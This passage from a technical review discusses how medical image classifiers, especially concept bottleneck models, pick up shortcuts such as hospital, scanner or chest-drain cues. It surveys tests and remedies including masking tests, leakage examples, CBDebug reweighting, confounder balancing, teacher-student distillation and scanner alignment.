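Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, designed tests for this problem, building on work by Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) on spurious correlations in concept models. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the image that settles whether the concept is present. A sound detector's score should not depend on anything outside it. In their masking test, they cover the region of some other concept that doesn't overlap with this one, and measure

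change = |score on the masked image − score on the original|

On a knee X-ray, for example, covering the outer side of the joint should not affect the detector's score for bone spurs on the inner side. If that score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the detector was using something on the outer side.

A harsher test searches for the change outside the region that moves the score most, even if no real image would look like the result. A milder test uses only real images and finds the two with the same true concept value whose scores differ most. Because this milder test uses the largest difference, one unusual image that the detector gets wrong can produce a bad result, whichever region the detector used.

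Raman and colleagues found that many concept models in practical use depend on the wrong regions, even in data without shortcuts, because their detectors cannot always distinguish one concept from another. Their examples are everyday objects, such as fruit in a bowl, not scans. On a chest X-ray, their tests could expose a detector that uses a drain far from the pleural line. But a detector that uses scanner noise within the right region would pass, as would any detector for a concept that involves the whole image.

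### Scores that carry extra information

A detector can also identify its concept correctly and still pass on other information, a problem called leakage (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021, cited by Raman and colleagues).

Suppose a pneumonia model has one concept, "hazy patch", and trains on 400 films from two hospitals. Its hazy-patch detector scores films from hospital A slightly higher, perhaps because they are grainier.

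| Film | Concept score | Films | Films with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze, hospital A | 0.95 | 100 | 90 |
| Haze, hospital B | 0.85 | 100 | 40 |
| No haze, hospital A | 0.15 | 100 | 60 |
| No haze, hospital B | 0.05 | 100 | 10 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector is right about haze in all 400 films. If the final step of the model receives only "haze" or "no haze", its best option is to label every hazy film pneumonia, which is right for 260 films (65%). If it receives the exact scores, it can label films "pneumonia" at 0.95 and 0.15 and "healthy" at 0.85 and 0.05, which is right for 300 films (75%). With the exact scores, the diagnosis depends entirely on the hospital, even though the concept prediction is perfect by the usual measure.

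A weighted sum could not split up a single score in this way. But with several concepts, it could subtract one score from another that measures nearly the same finding, leaving mostly the difference between the hospitals.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in this example, but it would also discard information about uncertainty, since 0.55 and 0.95 both become 1. With many concepts, rounding may not stop the leak, because the pattern of mistakes can still identify a hospital. Another control is to train the final step on the findings radiologists recorded, so it never learns to interpret the decimals. This made Koh and colleagues' knee model slightly less accurate, perhaps because it ruled out leakage, or because the final step could no longer learn to correct for the detectors' typical mistakes.

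Allowing for mistakes has a drawback of its own, which *TRACE* (2026) addresses in a concept model that judges how a brain tumour has responded to treatment. Suppose a detector always measures a 10-millimetre tumour as 12 millimetres, and the final step learns to discount the figure. When a doctor corrects it to 10, the final step discounts that too, and the corrected input leads to a worse answer. To prevent this, the developers of *TRACE* mixed true and predicted scores during training:

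score used = m × true score + (1 − m) × predicted score

Training randomly sets m to 1 or 0 for each concept and adds a penalty when the model's answers with and without the true scores disagree. In a comparison of the model's components, this training contributed the most to performance. It makes a doctor's corrections safer, but it doesn't stop a detector from learning a shortcut.

### Findings missing from the list

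When a patient lies on their back, air from a collapsed lung tends to collect at the front of the chest. The X-ray may then show an unusually deep, dark groove beside the diaphragm and no pleural line. A model whose only concept is the pleural line would miss the collapsed lung, however well it detects that line. An ordinary network could learn to use the groove.

An incomplete list also encourages leakage, because the less of the diagnosis the named findings explain, the more a model can lower its training penalty by passing other information through them. Adding a separate path for information the list omits would also let the model use shortcuts, as KnoBo's side-path comparison suggested.

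Developers often cannot tell whether a concept list is complete. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) examined the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. Photographs of birds appear in 72 of the papers, the CheXpert chest X-rays in seven and the knee X-rays in six. Both X-ray collections lack some concept labels. In CheXpert, a label can be missing because the radiologist's report did not mention the finding, even though it may have been present. Nobody designed these collections for teaching concepts, so it is unclear which of their concepts matter to the diagnosis.

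Adding concepts to the list is expensive, because labelling m concepts costs about m times as much as labelling one. Skirzyński and colleagues instead generate artificial tasks, such as classifying cartoon robots, in which they know exactly which features determine the answer. These tasks can show whether a fault lies in a model or in its data, but not how often medical concept lists are incomplete.

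### Concept models under noise and image changes

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how concept models cope with altered images. Neither used medical images.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) added noise, fog, missing patches and other damage to everyday photographs and pictures of birds. The accuracy of three concept models fell by up to 66 percentage points on the everyday photographs and 73 on the birds. The models still gave an explanation each time, but under the most severe damage the highest-scoring concept changed in 82–91% of everyday photographs and 89–100% of bird pictures, depending on the model.

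The underlying network's internal numbers changed much less than the concept scores. In one of the models, 2,048 concepts had nearly equal scores, and the model divided each score by its usual spread. Damage to a picture of a cockatoo lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. Because the spread was only about 0.00003, the standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model's answer changed to "egret".

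The researchers then discarded the concepts whose scores moved most and retrained the final step. On moderately damaged images, accuracy rose by 0.7–1.3 points for everyday photographs and 1.8–9.5 for birds. On undamaged images, it fell by at most 1.6 points. But a simple classifier on the same network without a concept layer was more accurate than all three concept models on both damaged and undamaged images.

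The other study, *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), compared an ordinary classifier with a bottleneck model built on the same kind of network. The researchers generated images and either changed them gradually or switched attributes on and off. On birds, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often at every strength of alteration, but only one difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. On a simpler set of everyday objects, both models almost always kept their answers. The researchers conclude that a bottleneck changes which alterations a model is sensitive to but does not make it more robust overall.

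We can't predict how a medical model would perform from these figures, because scans don't have fog and their noise differs from the noise in photographs. The blood cell models that failed when the laboratory used a different stain are more relevant evidence that medical concept scores can be fragile too.

### Grounding, removing and retraining concepts

One way to expose a faulty detector is to make the model compute its answer from concepts in particular regions. The model in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) cuts an image into regions, scores the concepts in each, and adds up the results:

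score for a class = sum over regions of (weight of the region × evidence in the region)

The explanation uses the same terms as the answer, so a radiologist could see that the evidence for "pleural line" came from a region containing a drain. On images of birds with their usual backgrounds switched, the method's accuracy in the worst group was 72.0%, compared with 65.1% for the best other concept model. The method needs a list of concepts, and three large pretrained models must first process each new image. Like a saliency map, it shows where the evidence is but not which property mattered.

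If an expert does spot a bad concept, the obvious response is to delete it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, explain why deletion may not be enough. Other concepts may carry some of the same information, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may have learned too little else. Their method, CBDebug, therefore uses the deleted concept to guide retraining:

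1. Score every training image for the unwanted concept.
2. Give more weight to images that break its link with the diagnosis.
3. Alter some of the images that fit the link, then retrain the model on the weighted set.

For the second step, they train a classifier to tell the real data from a copy with shuffled diagnoses. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the image's weight is η/(1 − η). Suppose half the training films show a collapsed lung, and drains appear in 80% of these and 10% of the healthy films. Shuffling would put drains in 45% of both groups. A film of a collapsed lung without a drain then gets a weight of 55/20, or 2.75, and a healthy film with a drain gets 45/10, or 4.5. Films of collapsed lungs with drains and healthy films without them get weights of about 0.6. In the weighted data, a drain no longer predicts the diagnosis.

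CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model on benchmarks with known false correlations. It requires no drain labels, but the model must have learned "drain" as a separate concept that an expert can recognise. A model is less likely to learn a scanner's noise pattern as such a concept.

### What other remedies require

Developers can also try to prevent shortcuts without specifying any clinical findings. These remedies require different knowledge or data beforehand:

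| Remedy | What developers need |
|---|---|
| Balancing the data | The confounder's value for every training image, and some images that break the pattern |
| Separating disease and confounder features | The confounder's value for every training image |
| Pretraining on medical images | A large medical collection, but no knowledge of the confounder |
| Learning from a specialist teacher | A small set of images free of the shortcut |
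| Aligning scanners | The same specimens scanned on several machines |
| Supervising regions or gaze | Outlines of the relevant area, or recordings of where radiologists looked |

### Balancing the data and separating the confounder

Müller and Berens compared several of these methods in their February 2026 benchmark. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert films, where the confounder was patient sex, and drusen (deposits under the retina) on OCT scans, where it was a deliberately added filter that removed some fine detail. The link between confounder and disease held in 95% of the images in each training set but was broken in 95% of those in the hardest test.

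Balancing means showing the network the rare combinations more often. Out of 1,000 training films, 475 might come from patients of one sex with effusion and 475 from patients of the other sex without it, leaving 25 films for each of the other two combinations. The network would have to see each of those 50 films 19 times as often as each of the others. Balancing is impossible if the training set has no films of the rare combinations to repeat.

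Separation divides the network's internal numbers into two sets, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and penalises any statistical dependence between them:

loss = diagnosis and confounder loss + λ × dependence(z₁, z₂)

Distance correlation measures the dependence between the two sets of numbers and is 0 only if they are independent. Mutual information also measures dependence, but another network has to estimate it. Adversarial training instead uses a single set of numbers and penalises the network if a second classifier can predict the confounder from them.

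| Method | AUC, X-rays, link reversed | AUC, OCT, link reversed | Sex predicted from disease features | Training time, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 minutes |
| Balancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 minutes |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 minutes |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 minutes |
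| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 minutes |

On X-rays, balancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement and was the quickest method. Adding distance correlation removed more information about sex but barely changed the AUC. On OCT scans, combining the two did better than balancing alone, though the results of balancing varied considerably between training runs.

The distance correlation penalty did little on X-rays without balancing. One likely reason is that the disease is correlated with sex in the skewed data. Even a perfect set of disease features would then depend on sex, and the penalty would discourage the network from learning them. Mutual information worked without balancing, so this can't be the whole explanation.

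The benefit also depended on how strongly the confounder was linked to the disease. For the planted filter, the methods clearly helped only when the confounder predicted the disease in about 90% of cases or more, while for sex some methods already helped at 70–85%. All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, and each experiment had one known confounder. Müller and Berens warn that a network prevented from using one shortcut may switch to another.

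### Pretraining on medical images

Juodelyte and colleagues trained networks on images with a planted cue that matched the diagnosis. Networks pretrained on everyday photographs and networks pretrained on medical scans did about equally well on new images where the cue still matched the diagnosis, so these results would have given a developer no reason to prefer either.

The two networks differed when the cue was reversed in testing. After the researchers slightly smoothed the diseased CT scans in training, the AUC of the network pretrained on photographs fell from 0.70 to 0.01, and that of the network pretrained on medical scans from 0.83 to 0.60. Pretraining on medical scans helped less with the tag described earlier and with patient sex on chest X-rays.

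Medical pretraining gave no clear advantage on X-rays with faint grain added. The pretraining collection had CT, MRI and ultrasound scans but no X-rays, so the network may never have learned to ignore that kind of noise. Networks with medical pretraining also took about twice as long to train on the new task, averaging 141 passes through the data compared with 72.

In a review of 473 studies with controlled comparisons, Phuntsho and colleagues likewise found no consistent ranking of the methods for adapting newer, large pretrained models to medical images.

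### A specialist teacher

A developer who cannot clean a whole dataset may still be able to clean a small part of it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) trained a "teacher" network on a clean fifth of the data, then a "student" network on the rest, where every case of the disease had a planted mark. Small classifiers attached to the layers of both networks estimated the diagnosis, and training penalized the student when its estimates differed from the teacher's.

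The researchers trained the networks to detect collapsed lungs on CheXpert films and tested them on MIMIC films from another institution, without planted marks:

| Planted mark in training | AUC, ordinary network | AUC, student with a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole film | 0.461 | 0.733 |
| Square in a fixed place | 0.548 | 0.759 |
| Square in varying places | 0.688 | 0.763 |

A network trained on the original films, with no planted marks, had an AUC of 0.737. In an internal test where the marks were equally common in both classes, students had AUCs of 0.69–0.76 when the teacher guided their intermediate layers as well as their final answers, compared with 0.61–0.68 when they learned only from its final answers. In a similar experiment on skin images, a teacher trained on only 56 images reduced the bias, though larger clean sets worked better.

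The ordinary network in the table saw no clean films, so some of the gain may come from adding them. The student also still relied partly on the noise shortcut. Its sensitivity differed by 0.377 between films that fitted the training pattern and films that broke it, compared with 0.131 for the network trained without planted marks.

The method doesn't require labels for the shortcut in the large dataset, but someone must be confident that the small dataset is free of it. Here the teacher's films were free only of the planted marks. CheXpert may contain other shortcuts, such as chest drains, and a teacher that relied on drains could pass that reliance on to its student.

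### The same tissue on several scanners

For microscope slides, researchers can directly separate the scanner's effect from the disease's by scanning the same tissue on several machines. *SCORPION* (2025) provides a dataset of 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. Ten aligned regions from each slide give 480 sets of five images, and the images within each set differ only in the scanner.

*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) uses scans of this kind for ScanGen, a training method meant to make a model respond the same way to the same tissue whichever scanner produced the image. The researchers measured the coefficient of variation of a model's scores for the same specimen, which is the standard deviation across scanners divided by the mean. If a model gave one specimen scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on three scanners, the coefficient would be about 0.12. ScanGen lowered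 it for all five pathology models they tested. One of them was UNI, which depended on the scanner even though a plot of its internal numbers had shown no obvious grouping by scanner.

ScanGen's alignment needs no disease labels, but it does need repeated scans of the same stained slide. Those scans cannot train a model to ignore differences in how laboratories stain tissue, and taking repeated X-rays would expose patients to extra radiation. Lower variation between scanners also does not by itself mean more accurate diagnosis, because a model could give the same wrong answer on every scanner.

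### Showing the model where to look

Training a model on outlines of the disease is a looser requirement than naming findings, because outlines show where the evidence should be but not what it is. The outlined pneumothorax films in Munich are the most relevant medical evidence for this approach. The AUC gap between patients with and without a chest tube was less than half as large for the algorithm trained on more outlines, though that algorithm also had other extra data.

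Outlining the organ is cheaper than outlining the disease, because software can do it. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, penalised a chest X-ray network whenever its saliency map was brighter outside the lungs than inside:

penalty = max(0, brightness outside the lungs − brightness inside)

The network's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, rose from 0.899 to 0.931 with this penalty and a second one against relying too heavily on shape, texture or brightness alone. The improvement is weak evidence that the network avoided shortcuts. The researchers flipped, rotated and otherwise altered films to enlarge the smaller classes before splitting the data, so versions of the same film could be in both the training and test sets. The films also came from many sources, and networks can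 identify an X-ray's source from the lungs alone.

In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a network classified breast ultrasounds reliably even though its relevance map often highlighted tissue outside the lesion. They report that pretraining with lesion outlines shifted the highlighting towards the lesion, and that pairing images with short medical texts worked better still. However, the network was a transformer, which can store information about the whole image in its representation of any one part, so highlighting outside the lesion doesn't prove that the network used the background.

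Radiologists' eye movements can replace hand-drawn outlines. *Follow My Eye* (2022) trained networks to attend to where a radiologist had looked, and reported better classification with all three types of network tested. In one experiment, gaze recordings for 100 images helped a network trained on 400 images. The networks' attention maps also fitted the abnormalities more closely. But the recordings require eye-tracking equipment and radiologists' time, and a radiologist may look at a drain or a marker as well. Neither gaze nor outlines can rule out a cue within the lesion, such as contrast or noise.

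### Comparisons on the same data

The gains above can't be ranked, because the tests differ in the disease, the strength of the shortcut and the measure of success. In KnoBo's tests, for example, no training images broke the link between confounder and diagnosis, so balancing could not have worked. In Müller and Berens' benchmark, 5% of the training images broke the link and balancing worked well, but the benchmark included no concept bottleneck model.

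Of these studies, only Eisenberg and colleagues compare concept models with dedicated remedies for shortcuts on the same data, and they used pictures of birds and computer-generated dogs rather than medical images. They report that methods such as GroupDRO can reach higher worst-group accuracy than their concept model but don't explain their answers in terms of concepts and regions. The knee X-ray collection would suit a medical version of this comparison, since it includes radiologists' scores for ten concepts and each patient's age, sex and recruitment site.
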